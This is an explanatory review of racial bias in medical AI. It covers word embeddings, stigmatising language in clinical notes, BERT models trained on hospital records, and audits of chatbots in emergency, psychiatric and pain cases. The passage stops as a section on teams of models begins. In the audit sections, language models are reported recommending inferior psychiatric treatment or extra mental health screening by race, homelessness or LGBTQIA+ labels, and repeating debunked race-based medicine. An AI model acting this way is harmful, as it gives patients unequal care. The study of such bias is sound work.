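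First names also avoid the problem with colours. One of the original WEAT tests compared African-American and White names with pleasant and unpleasant words, and it reproduced a bias that psychologists had measured in people. However, WEAT's results depend on how common the words are and on who chose the lists, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

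### Embeddings trained on medical text

News articles are an odd source for a psychiatric tool, and embeddings trained on medical text generally work better on medical tasks. These medical embeddings also show how clinicians write about race. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in ICU Notes Using Word-Embedding Neural Network Models*, Cobert and colleagues (2024) trained embeddings on intensive care notes from two hospitals, then measured the cosine similarity between racial or ethnic descriptors, such as "African-American", and words for violence, passivity and failure to follow treatment.

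In notes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston from 2001 to 2012, Black descriptors were closer than White descriptors to words for violence. But in notes from the University of California, San Francisco, from 2012 to 2022, Black descriptors were further than White descriptors from these words, though they were closer than Latinx descriptors to words for passivity and noncompliance.

The hospitals differ in both place and period, so the study can't show whether the reversal reflects ten years of progress or the California setting. The study also trained its embeddings only on passages in which a clinician chose to mention race, which clinicians may do more readily when a patient is difficult. Still, the reversal means that an audit of one hospital's embedding is weak evidence about another's.

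The Boston hospital matters more than most because it is the source of MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records that many developers use to train medical language models. Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2021), in *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, studied two models trained on its notes. Their subject was gender, but the method could be used for race. They found the main direction, g, that separates male from female words, then averaged the size of its similarity to the N terms in a medical category:

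Direct bias = (1/N) × Σ |cos(w, g)|

The vertical bars discard the sign, so a category scores high if half its diagnoses lean strongly towards men and half towards women.

Sogancioglu and colleagues separate "accurate" biases, which match medical statistics, from "conflicting" ones, which don't. Placing breast cancer closer to women is accurate and helps a model. They count placing depression closer to men as conflicting, because women receive that diagnosis more often. The link between race and schizophrenia that worries people would count as accurate under this test, because the test can't show whether the diagnoses behind the statistics were right.

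### Where these embeddings were used

A 2018 model by Coppersmith and colleagues is the closest to a working tool in Straw and Callison-Burch's review. It estimates suicide risk from social media posts and started from pretrained GloVe vectors. Entrants in a research competition also used GloVe and Word2Vec to screen Reddit posts for suicide risk. Straw and Callison-Burch name no hospital that used any of these systems on its patients. Lange and colleagues report that software for sorting job applications often uses both types of embedding.

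Word2Vec also works on medical codes instead of words. *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* trained it on patients' records with a vocabulary of 157,145 codes, and the closest code to diabetes was uncontrolled type 2 diabetes (similarity 0.91). Such an embedding has no word "Black" to test, but the codes could still reveal race, as other medical inputs do.

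For text, contextual embeddings have largely replaced static ones. *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (2021) lists ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 as examples, along with Clinical BERT, trained on MIMIC-III notes. These models compute a new vector each time a word appears, so "White" in "White House" gets a different vector from "White" in "54-year-old White man". Contextual models can also carry racial bias, which Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined in *Hurtful words* using a BERT model trained on hospital notes.

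The older work is still partly relevant because large language models also begin by looking up a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, and only then adjust it for context. Vig and colleagues found that this first layer affected gender bias in generated text more than any other layer did.

### Does a bias score predict harm?

A link between "Black" and a diagnosis can affect a patient only if the patient's text contains "Black" or related language and the prediction model gives weight to the part of the vector that encodes the link. Training sets those weights, so it may remove the association's effect or amplify it.

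Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT scores predict unequal errors in finished systems. They trained embeddings with Word2Vec and a similar method, fastText, then made each embedding more or less biased by rebalancing the training text or by moving word vectors together or apart. They used each version to build a system for one of two tasks and compared the system's errors across groups. The tasks were working out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", and detecting hate speech, in English and Spanish.

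Tests of hundreds of models showed no reliable correlation. For pronouns, there was a moderate positive correlation with Word2Vec and none with fastText. For hate speech, most conditions showed no correlation, and some showed a negative one. The direction of the unequal errors could also depend on the software. Before any changes, the English fastText systems were 10 points more precise on hate speech aimed at men than on hate speech aimed at women, while the Word2Vec systems were 4 points less precise on hate speech aimed at men.

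A later re-analysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), partly defends the scores. It argues that the WEAT word lists and the tasks measured different biases. With word lists taken from the tasks themselves, the correlation rose to moderate or high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. An embedding with a perfect WEAT score of 0 still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that bias scores for language models also depend on the data used. One score that had correlated strongly with unequal errors barely correlated with them (r² = 0.025) when the researchers calculated it on a different dataset.

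These experiments concern gender and migrants, and none is medical, so applying them to race and psychiatry takes some extrapolation. Still, pronouns and job titles are about the easiest case for WEAT because the test and the task share so many words, while a psychiatric risk model would use the association much less directly. Newer models seem no easier to judge by bias scores, since *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a score can change while a system's behaviour stays the same.

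### Does removing a direction remove the bias?

The best-known repair comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), by Bolukbasi and colleagues. They found the direction that separates male from female words and removed it from words that should be neutral. If g is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new vector is:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Suppose a developer applies the formula to race in a three-dimensional embedding, where g is (1, 0, 0) and a positive first coordinate means a word is more closely associated with "Black". The formula sets that coordinate to zero.

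| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| schizophrenia | (2, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 1) |
| noncompliant | (2, 4, 2) | (0, 4, 2) |
| depression | (−2, 1, 4) | (0, 1, 4) |
| tearful | (−2, 2, 4) | (0, 2, 4) |

None of the words now leans either way along g, but "schizophrenia" still has a similarity of 0.98 with "noncompliant" and only 0.47 with "depression". The words that used to lean towards "Black" are still close to each other, and a model can use the second coordinate to tell them from the others.

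In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings and could still recover the gender information from the distances between supposedly neutral words. They concluded that the effect was "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it".

Lange and colleagues cite an objection by Schröder and colleagues, who think the leftover clusters may reflect something other than bias. In the example, "schizophrenia" and "noncompliant" might be close because both are common in notes from psychiatric wards. That could well be true of some clusters, but we can't tell which from distances alone. Nor can we assume that a debiased embedding is safe because it scores well. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided this kind of debiasing in their own experiments because they expected it to improve WEAT scores without changing the errors of the finished system.

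## Clinical notes and the models trained on them

Hospital language models are often trained on clinical notes, in which doctors and nurses describe patients in their own words. If those words differ by the patient's race, a model can learn the difference during training, and the new notes it processes can contain it too.

### Negative descriptions of patients

Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched the history and physical notes of 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre for 15 descriptors, including "noncompliant", "agitated" and "refused". These notes record why a patient came, the patient's background and the treatment plan. A word search alone would have been misleading, because "compliant" can be praise and a "non-compliant balloon" is a piece of equipment. The researchers therefore classified 6,818 sentences by hand and used them to train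 a model that classified the rest.

Among Black patients, 1,264 of 11,192 (11.3%) had at least one negative descriptor, compared with 216 of 5,479 White patients (3.9%). After adjustment for age, sex, insurance, marital status, other illnesses and the place of treatment, Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of White patients (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 3.24). Mental illness and drug use don't explain the gap, since the odds ratio was 2.88 when the researchers left out patients with those diagnoses or delirium.

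The study can't show whether clinicians described the same behaviour differently. Some patients did refuse treatment. Sun and colleagues accept that "noncompliant" may reflect a patient's money problems or distrust of doctors, but the next person to open the record sees only the word. The word may also spread, because clinicians copy old text into new notes. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had typed only 18% of the text in inpatient progress notes. If a model is trained on such notes, its training data includes every copy of the label.

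Estimates of how common stigmatising language is depend heavily on how it is defined. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type of note. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* reports that Black patients had higher odds than White patients of having stigmatising language in their notes, but also 1.19 times the odds of having language that respected their preferences.

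Software now drafts many notes from recordings of visits. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 AI-drafted sections with the versions that clinicians signed. The share with at least one stigmatising term rose from 21.4% in the drafts to 24.0% in the signed versions, because clinicians added more such terms (7,253) than they removed (4,014). But about a third of the terms counted in the drafts were the word "control", which could easily refer to a patient's blood sugar. The additions included 109 uses of "refused" and 11 of "poor historian", which are closer to what Sun's team was looking for.

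### Pain in intensive care notes

Notes can also differ in what they leave out. In *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, Markowitz (2022) counted words in 1.8 million intensive care notes from the Boston database MIMIC-III. The word "pain" appeared in 22.7% of notes about White patients, 19.8% of notes about Black patients and 14.7% of notes about Asian patients.

Those percentages don't account for diagnosis. If more of the White patients were recovering from surgery, pain would appear more often in their notes even if staff gave every patient equal attention.

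In a broader comparison, Markowitz adjusted for diagnosis, patient and author, and the differences were tiny. Negative emotion words, a category that includes "pain", made up 1.42% of the words in notes about White patients and 1.39% in notes about Black patients. The average note has 271 words, so the difference is about one word in every 12 notes. With 1.8 million notes, even a difference this small is statistically significant.

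Markowitz's interpretation is less reliable than his counts. He treats both more emotion words about women and fewer about Black patients as signs of bias. Both interpretations could be right, but a theory is hard to test if either result would support it, and he made no predictions about ethnicity in advance. The software also counted "lead" as a sign of a doctor's mental effort in notes where it meant an electrode on a heart tracing.

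### Negative sentences and schizophrenia

*Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2025) examined whether negative language is associated with a different diagnosis. The study used the first psychiatric note from each patient's emergency visits, covering 29,005 patients at a large medical centre. Of these, 8,114 had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related disorder, and the rest had anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or a trauma-related disorder.

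A language model called Mistral labelled each sentence as negative, neutral or positive, after a prompt that told it to read as though it were the patient. The researchers then calculated the negative sentence ratio:

NSR = negative sentences / all sentences

The average was 0.28 for patients with schizophrenia and 0.22 for the others. Black patients' notes had a slightly larger share of negative sentences than other groups' notes because they were shorter, not because they had more negative sentences.

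Adding the NSR to the statistical model lowered the odds ratio for schizophrenia in Black patients compared with White patients from 1.10 to 1.05, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.054). Valentine and colleagues conclude that the NSR captures some of what the model had attributed to race.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The second model lets the racial gap grow with the share of negative sentences, so 1.05 applies only to patients with no negative sentences at all. The interaction term is 1.16, and the average NSR for Black patients is 0.24. At that level the gap is:

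1.05 × 1.16^0.24 = 1.09

This is almost the same as the original 1.10.

The odds ratios also seem to be on the wrong scale. The paper's counts give Black patients 2.1 times the odds of White patients before adjustment. For patients with a history of trauma, the counts give an odds ratio of 0.14, but the paper reports about 0.7. It also reports statistics that normally accompany a linear regression, so the researchers probably fitted one and converted its results as if they came from a logistic model. If so, "1.10" means that Black patients' chance of the diagnosis was about 10 percentage points higher, a large gap.

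The association between negative language and a schizophrenia diagnosis doesn't show that the language led to the diagnosis. The note and the diagnosis come from the same visit, and a psychiatrist who already suspects schizophrenia may describe the patient in more negative terms. Severe illness could also produce both. "He is shouting at voices and hasn't washed for a week" is a negative sentence, but it is also evidence of psychosis. Or a biased clinician may have written a harsher note and chosen a harsher diagnosis, without either causing the other.

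Valentine and colleagues think severity is a less likely explanation because Mistral refused to label some of the most explicit sentences, such as those about self-harm and assault. But fewer than 1% of sentences lacked a label at first, and the team ran many of those again, so the count still includes plenty of ordinary symptoms. The labels are also rough. In a check of 90 sentences, 78% of those Mistral labeled negative were negative, and it identified 70% of the negative sentences. The team suggests extracting each patient's symptoms from the notes and adjusting for them, which would be a much better test.

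### Vectors that change with the sentence

Unlike a static embedding, a contextual one adjusts each word's vector to fit the rest of the sentence. In BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, each layer calculates how relevant every other word is and takes a weighted average:

new vector for word i = Σ (weight of word j for word i) × (vector for word j)

The real model transforms the vectors before and after this step, and repeats the process through many layers.

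Suppose the starting vector for "discharge" is (1, 1), where the first number relates to leaving hospital and the second to fluids. "Home" is (4, 0) and "wound" is (0, 4). If the model gives equal weight to "discharge" and its neighbour, the vector for "discharge" becomes (2.5, 0.5) in "discharge home" and (0.5, 2.5) in "wound discharge". These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.38, whereas a static embedding would give "discharge" the same vector in both phrases.

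BERT is trained to fill in blanks. The training software hides some words in a passage, and the model estimates the probability of each possible word from the text on both sides. No one has to label the notes, so developers can train it on millions of them.

Race can also affect a prediction through the vectors for other words, because a word's vector depends on the words around it. In "Black patient, agitated overnight", the word "Black" can change the vector for "agitated", which may change a classifier's prediction even if the classifier doesn't use the word "Black" directly.

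### Fifty-seven prediction tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this leads to unequal errors. They took SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on the MIMIC-III notes. They then froze the model and used its vectors to train 57 classifiers. One predicted death in hospital. The other 56 predicted 28 diagnoses or groups of diagnoses, once from all of a patient's notes and once from the first note only.

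For each task, the researchers compared sensitivity across groups and counted the statistically significant gaps. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false findings across many tests.

| Patients | Tasks with a sensitivity gap | Unfavourable to the group | Gaps after correction | Unfavourable after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
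| White | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Asian | 8 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| "Other" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On Medicaid | 20 | 16 | 19 | 16 |

With 57 tests at the 5% level, about three would be significant by chance even if no real gaps existed, so five significant results is not much more than expected. The two that remain significant after correction for multiple testing are better evidence, and both were unfavourable to Black patients. The evidence of gaps is considerably stronger for Hispanic patients and for people on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for those with low incomes.

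For each task, Zhang and colleagues compared a group with whichever other group differed from it most, so a gap reported for Black patients isn't necessarily a gap with White patients. If sensitivity were 60% for Black patients, 62% for White patients and 75% for Asian patients, the paper would record the 15-point gap between Black and Asian patients. Choosing the largest difference may also raise the rate of chance findings above the usual 5%.

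False alarms are a more consistent problem for Black patients in these results. Specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom the classifier correctly leaves unflagged, differed significantly in 11 tasks and was lower for Black patients in nine of them. After correction, it was still lower in seven. Zhang and colleagues emphasise sensitivity because they consider a missed diagnosis more harmful than a false alarm. That is reasonable for most of these conditions, but it means the difference in specificity gets less attention.

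The notes may not have caused all of the errors. Each classifier also received the patient's age and three severity scores, including SOFA, which overestimates Black patients' risk of death. The labels came from billing codes, so an undiagnosed condition counts as absent.

### "Sent to prison"

In the paper's best-known result, the model completed a sentence about a patient who "became belligerent and violent" and was "sent to" an unnamed place. The model filled in "hospital" when the sentence described the patient as "caucasian" or "white", and "prison" when it used "african", "african american" or "black".

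The sentence completion linking race to prison came from the original SciBERT, a model trained on scientific text, before Zhang and colleagues trained it on any hospital notes. They adapted the sentence from a real note, but it is a mistake to cite the result as the behaviour of a model trained on such notes. It is also a single example, which they used to introduce the problem, and it does not show how often the model would make the same association in other sentences.

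The paper does contain a systematic fill-in test, but that test was about gender. The researchers wrote many versions of sentences such as "[GEND] has a pmh of hiv" ("pmh" means past medical history) and measured how much the condition changed the probability of male and female words:

score = log (probability with the condition stated / probability without it)

For HIV, the model trained on notes had log scores of 0.616 for male words and −1.247 for female words, meaning that mentioning HIV made male words about 1.9 times as likely and female words about 0.3 times as likely. Male and female scores differed significantly for seven of eight topics, up from two in SciBERT, so training on the notes strengthened the associations.

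Some of that is accurate, since 65% of the patients with HIV in the database were men. But the model also leaned towards men for mental illness, although 52% of those patients were women. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) later extended this kind of test to race in another BERT model trained on the same notes, with White men as the reference group.

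### Why adversarial debiasing failed

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the group information while training the model. In adversarial debiasing, a second network, the discriminator, tries to predict the patient's group from the embedding. The main model learns to predict missing words while making the discriminator's job harder. In simplified form, it minimises:

language error − λ × discriminator error

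A larger λ puts more emphasis on hiding the group. The researchers set it to 1.

For gender, the number of tasks with a significant sensitivity gap fell from 13 to nine, but the number with a specificity gap stayed at 20. A new classifier could still predict gender from the "debiased" vectors, with an AUC of 0.87 instead of 0.92. When the team debiased for ethnicity, the number of sensitivity gaps involving Black patients rose from five to seven. Only two of the seven were unfavourable to them, down from four. After correction, though, there were two unfavourable gaps both before and after debiasing. (The paper's appendix seems to have swapped the headings for corrected and uncorrected results. These figures follow the order that matches its main results.)

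One likely reason is that the discriminator was too weak. It had three layers, while BERT is far larger and can encode information in patterns a small network doesn't find. Suppose the vectors for Black patients are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and those for White patients are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Neither number reveals race by itself, so a discriminator that only adds up weighted inputs would do no better than guessing. Another classifier could identify race perfectly by checking whether the signs match. A three-layer discriminator can detect this pattern but could miss more complicated ones. Zhang and colleagues considered it infeasible to train a discriminator as large as BERT.

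The discriminator also received only the final layer's summary of each passage, while the 57 classifiers used summaries from the last four layers. Group information could have remained in the other three.

Even with a perfect discriminator, removing all information about race from an embedding would have been a questionable goal. A classifier that relies on such an embedding will flag the same share of each group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 Black patients and 100 of 1,000 White patients have kidney disease, and the classifier flags 150 in each group. It will miss at least 50 Black patients who have the disease and wrongly flag at least 50 White patients who don't. Zhang and colleagues suggest debiasing later, when training the classifier for a particular diagnosis, because developers could then aim for equal sensitivity.

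### Race in notes that don't mention it

A simpler approach, deleting the words that name a patient's race, did not stop models from telling Black patients from White patients in *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022). The study used nursing notes on 28,032 patients from MIMIC-III, a Boston hospital dataset, and 29,807 from Columbia University's hospital in New York. With those words removed, models reached AUCs of 0.83 on the Boston notes and 0.78 on the New York notes. The Boston AUC was still 0.73 after the researchers also removed the 25 most predictive words for each race.

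Many of the clues were medical, such as "sickle" and "asthma", which pointed to Black patients because they have those conditions more often. Other clues are harder to justify. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed to White patients. Nurses should record such signs in everyone, so they may be missing them on dark skin. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a "husband" for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients.

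Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the redacted notes to 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. This comparison doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that doctors can't see signs of race that the models detect, though the conclusion may be right. The researchers chose four notes that a model had classified correctly, four that it had classified incorrectly and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so the model would have scored about 50% on the same ten. The best models also used all of a patient's notes together, while the physicians read one note per patient.

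The stronger conclusion is that redaction doesn't prevent a model from learning biased decisions. The team took notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults, randomly labelled half of them as having a condition that needed treatment, and invented treatment decisions that favoured White patients. When 80% of eligible White patients but only 70% of eligible Black patients got the treatment, a model trained on the redacted notes recommended it to Black patients about 3 percentage points less often. When the gap in the treatment decisions was 30 points, the gap in the model's recommendations was nearly 10 points.

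The gap shrinks because the model's inputs only partly reveal race. If they imply a 65% chance of being Black for the average Black patient and 35% for the average White patient, a 10-point bias becomes (0.65 − 0.35) × 10, or 3 points. The experiment used real notes but artificial treatment decisions, so it shows how the harm could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

Newer models also detect race from medical text. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) uses hospital summaries from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to identify internal features of Google's Gemma-2 models that predict a patient's race. The same hospital supplied the notes for much of the research in this field, including those used by Markowitz and Zhang and half of those used by Adam. The findings are therefore less independent than the number of papers suggests, and the hospital's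 writing habits may have shaped many of them.

### One sentence in the note

An experiment can change the wording of a clinical note while keeping the patient's condition the same, which none of the studies of existing records could do. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then replaced neutral phrases with stigmatising ones without changing the test results or vital signs. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" on it.

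All nine language models in the study tended to recommend less intensive care when given the stigmatising versions of the notes. Changing a single sentence shifted their recommendations, and more changes had a larger effect. The wording affected the recommendations far more than the patient's stated race, age or gender did, so a model could treat patients fairly with respect to stated race and still pass on a bias already in the note.

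Some of the changes altered the meaning as well as the tone. For one patient, "narcotic dependent" replaced a neutral statement that he had eight to ten pain crises a year and typically needed opioids in the emergency department. Some of the notes also contained as many as 21 stigmatising phrases, probably far more than most real notes do.

The effect on racial gaps would depend on how often negative descriptors appear in each group's notes. Suppose a model recommends too little care for 20% of patients with a negative descriptor and 5% of everyone else. At the descriptor rates Sun and colleagues found in Chicago, it would recommend too little care for 6.7% of Black patients and 5.6% of White patients, even if it ignored race.

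Huang and colleagues tried two fixes on the most affected model for each condition. Giving the model more time to reason reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Asking the model to rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding worked less well, apparently because the model often missed the phrases that were influencing it.

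## What audits of large language models have found

Harsh wording in a patient's notes can change a language model's advice. To test whether race can too, researchers run counterfactual audits, giving a model the same case several times and changing only the patient's stated or implied race. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from that change. Models recommended more urgent care for Black patients in some audits and worse psychiatric treatment in another. In a large audit of pain relief, race made almost no difference.

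### Early findings and newer models

Omiye and colleagues (2023) found that all four commercial chatbots they tested repeated debunked claims from race-based medicine, including outdated race-based formulas. Zack and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 stereotyped patients when it wrote fictional cases. It overrepresented Black patients among those with diseases such as sarcoidosis.

Two newer models did worse on the second test. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated it with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each model invented 1,000 patients for each of 18 conditions. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high with o3-mini and 31 points too high with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 points for GPT-4 in the earlier study.

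A model can fail this test even if it has accurate information about who gets the disease. Suppose 40% of patients with a condition are Black, 35% are White and 25% are Hispanic. A model that always describes the most typical patient will produce 100 Black patients in 100 requests, which is 60 percentage points above their actual share. Docking and colleagues raise this possibility. In a sample of 20 cases, they found that DeepSeek-R1's explanations used phrases like "more prevalent in" but gave no actual figures.

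Telling models to match the real racial mix of patients with a disease doesn't seem to be enough. Xing and Gouliev (2025, *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*) gave that instruction to GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all five still got the mix wrong for all ten diseases tested. This matters to anyone who uses a model to write teaching cases, but it is weak evidence of how a model would treat a real patient, whose race it doesn't choose.

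### Emergency cases

For *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) gave nine models 500 invented emergency cases. Each case had one version without a demographic label and 23 with a label such as Black, homeless or high-income. The models had to decide whether the patient was urgent, how much testing to do, whether to admit the patient, and whether a mental health assessment was needed. *Nature Medicine* published a larger version of the study in 2025, with 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million responses, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* TechTarget reports that half of those cases were real.

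The models rated Black patients as urgent slightly more often. In the 2024 version, the increase was 0.015 to 0.018 for Black patients and four other groups on a question with two possible answers, or fewer than two extra urgent ratings per 100 patients. Only two of the nine models showed a significant difference in urgency. One was Llama 3.1 70B, whose score for Black patients rose by 0.050, or about five extra urgent ratings per 100 patients. That result had a p-value of 0.035 and was one of many comparisons across labels and models, so it could easily be due to chance.

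Mental health assessments differed much more, but mostly for other groups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the published results as showing that models more often sent Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. The most striking figure, six to seven times as many mental health assessments, is for LGBTQIA+ patients, though the summary could wrongly suggest that all these groups had similar results.

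*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found a similar pattern in ten models' recommendations for patients with bowel complaints. The models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for homeless patients of every race than for patients with no sociodemographic label. The odds ratio was 1.63 for Black homeless patients, 1.49 for low-income patients and 1.48 for unemployed patients. Poverty seems to have been enough to trigger the recommendation, regardless of race.

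*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was no less biased than its predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-5 rated patients from several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing for them. It also recommended mental health screening in every case for patients with several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o did so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

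### Psychiatric treatment

In *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), Bouguettaya and colleagues examined whole treatment plans instead of multiple-choice answers. They gave ten psychiatric cases, covering five diagnoses, to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Llama 3 that runs on local computers. Each case had three versions, which omitted the patient's race, implied it or stated that the patient was African American. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist scored the 120 responses for bias.

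*Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias* reports that the models tested often proposed inferior treatment when a case stated or implied the patient's race. Their diagnoses changed much less, and most bias scores for diagnosis were 1.5 or lower on a scale from 0 to 3. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least.

This is the most direct recent evidence of models recommending worse care for Black patients, but it's thin. The study's 120 responses cover ten cases in three versions for four models, so each model answered each version once. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and one response per version can't separate that variation from the effect of race. There was also no White version, so the study can't rule out that models write a different plan whenever a case mentions race at all. The raters scored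 bias by comparing the versions with each other, so they presumably knew which was which.

### Pain, with race stated or implied by a name

Doctors in the US give Black patients less pain relief than White patients, so pain is an obvious place to look for bias that models may have inherited. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They tested some models with more than one group of settings, for a total of 24 configurations.

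The models read six cases the researchers had prepared, and most of them also read 50 cases written by a clinical expert. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman". Others gave only a name, such as Lakisha Washington or Greg Baker, though pronouns in the expert's cases still revealed the patient's sex. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Young and Matthews compared every group with White men.

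None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. With a more lenient correction, applied within each configuration, six differences were significant, and all favoured Black patients. The largest effect on treatment came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered an opioid to White men in 84% of responses and to Black men in about 94%. On the expert's cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points.

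Using names to suggest patients' race, instead of stating it, did not expose a bias against Black patients in pain ratings. Many researchers suspect that developers have trained models to be careful when they see the word "Black", and that a subtler cue would expose such a bias. With race stated, Black patients' pain ratings were higher than White patients' in 15 of 17 configurations, by a median of 0.03 points. With names, they were higher in 12 of 17, by a median of 0.02 points.

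One apparent bias depended on a single name. In the six-case test, Google's Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Nearly all of that gap came from the name Greg Baker, for which the model rated pain 0.13 points below the other groups. For Todd Walsh, the other White man's name, the difference was only 0.01 points. Researchers using one name per group could have reported this gap as a finding about race.

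The results for opioids are less certain than those for pain ratings. On the six cases, the data couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. On the expert's cases, the uncertainty was smaller but still reached about 16 points for some comparisons. Nine of the 17 configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time. In those configurations, Black patients could hardly have been offered opioids more often than White men, but they could have been offered them much less often, so the ceiling would not have hidden the kind of undertreatment seen in hospitals. Cases where doctors disagree about whether to give an opioid would still be a harder test.

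How often the high dose was recommended varied far more by model than by the patient's race. For the same White men, Gemma 3 recommended it in 6% of responses and the smallest Llama model in 93%.

Two older studies that Young and Matthews describe suggest that racial bias in how language models assess pain has faded over time. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients' pain differently by race and gender. But GPT-4 and Gemini showed no effect of race on pain ratings or opioid recommendations in 40 real cases, each rewritten for every combination of race and sex.

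### Retrieval as a repair

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages before it answers. This might reduce bias by basing the answer on evidence instead of associations from training. Xing and Gouliev first measured how much five models' diagnoses differed by patients' race without retrieval, then tested whether retrieval reduced those differences.

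The researchers gave each model ten emergency cases, each in four versions that labelled the patient Black, White, Hispanic or Asian. They ran each version ten times, and each time the model ranked ten possible diagnoses. They recorded where the experts' top three diagnoses ranked, counting a missing one as 11th, and compared every pair of races within each case, for a total of 60 comparisons per model.

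| Model | Significant differences, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4 |
| Grok 3 | 8 |

Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 60 tests, so only Grok 3 stands out. The paper doesn't report which race had the better lists. The pairs that recurred in Gemini, Llama and Grok were Asian versus Black patients and Asian versus White patients.

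Xing and Gouliev tried to reduce the racial differences in DeepSeek V3, the model with the smallest differences. They added a web search and a store of real cases with experts' lists of diagnoses, and told the software to give the store 90% of the weight. The average difference between races fell from 0.26 places in the list to 0.16, but the number of significant differences rose from none to one.

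This is a small gain for a model with little bias to remove, and it may not come from better reasoning. The store held the same kind of expert lists the researchers used to mark the answers, and they don't report excluding the ten test cases. If those cases were in the store, the software could look up the answer for a patient of any race. The researchers also measured whether the model's lists were similar across races but didn't test whether retrieval made them more accurate.

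A test of a commercial product gives a better idea of what retrieval can do. OpenEvidence bases its answers on medical literature, and tens of thousands of US doctors use it every day. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* put Omar's four questions to it, with 100 emergency cases and 20 labels. Its answers were consistent across groups on urgency, testing and treatment. On mental health screening they were not:

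| Label on the case | Share of responses recommending mental health screening |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Transgender | 22% to 24% |
| Black transgender woman | 47% |
| Homeless | 78% to 87% |

Race seems to add to the effect of being transgender here. The results may be uneven because retrieval helps when there is a guideline to retrieve. Plenty of documents explain how to investigate chest pain, but few are likely to cover whether a homeless man with chest pain also needs a psychiatric assessment, so the model may rely on its own associations.

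### Teams of models

Some developers have several models discuss a case before answering, expecting the group to correct its members' mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether discussion also corrects racial differences. The study used 120 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the Boston database used in much of the research on clinical notes.

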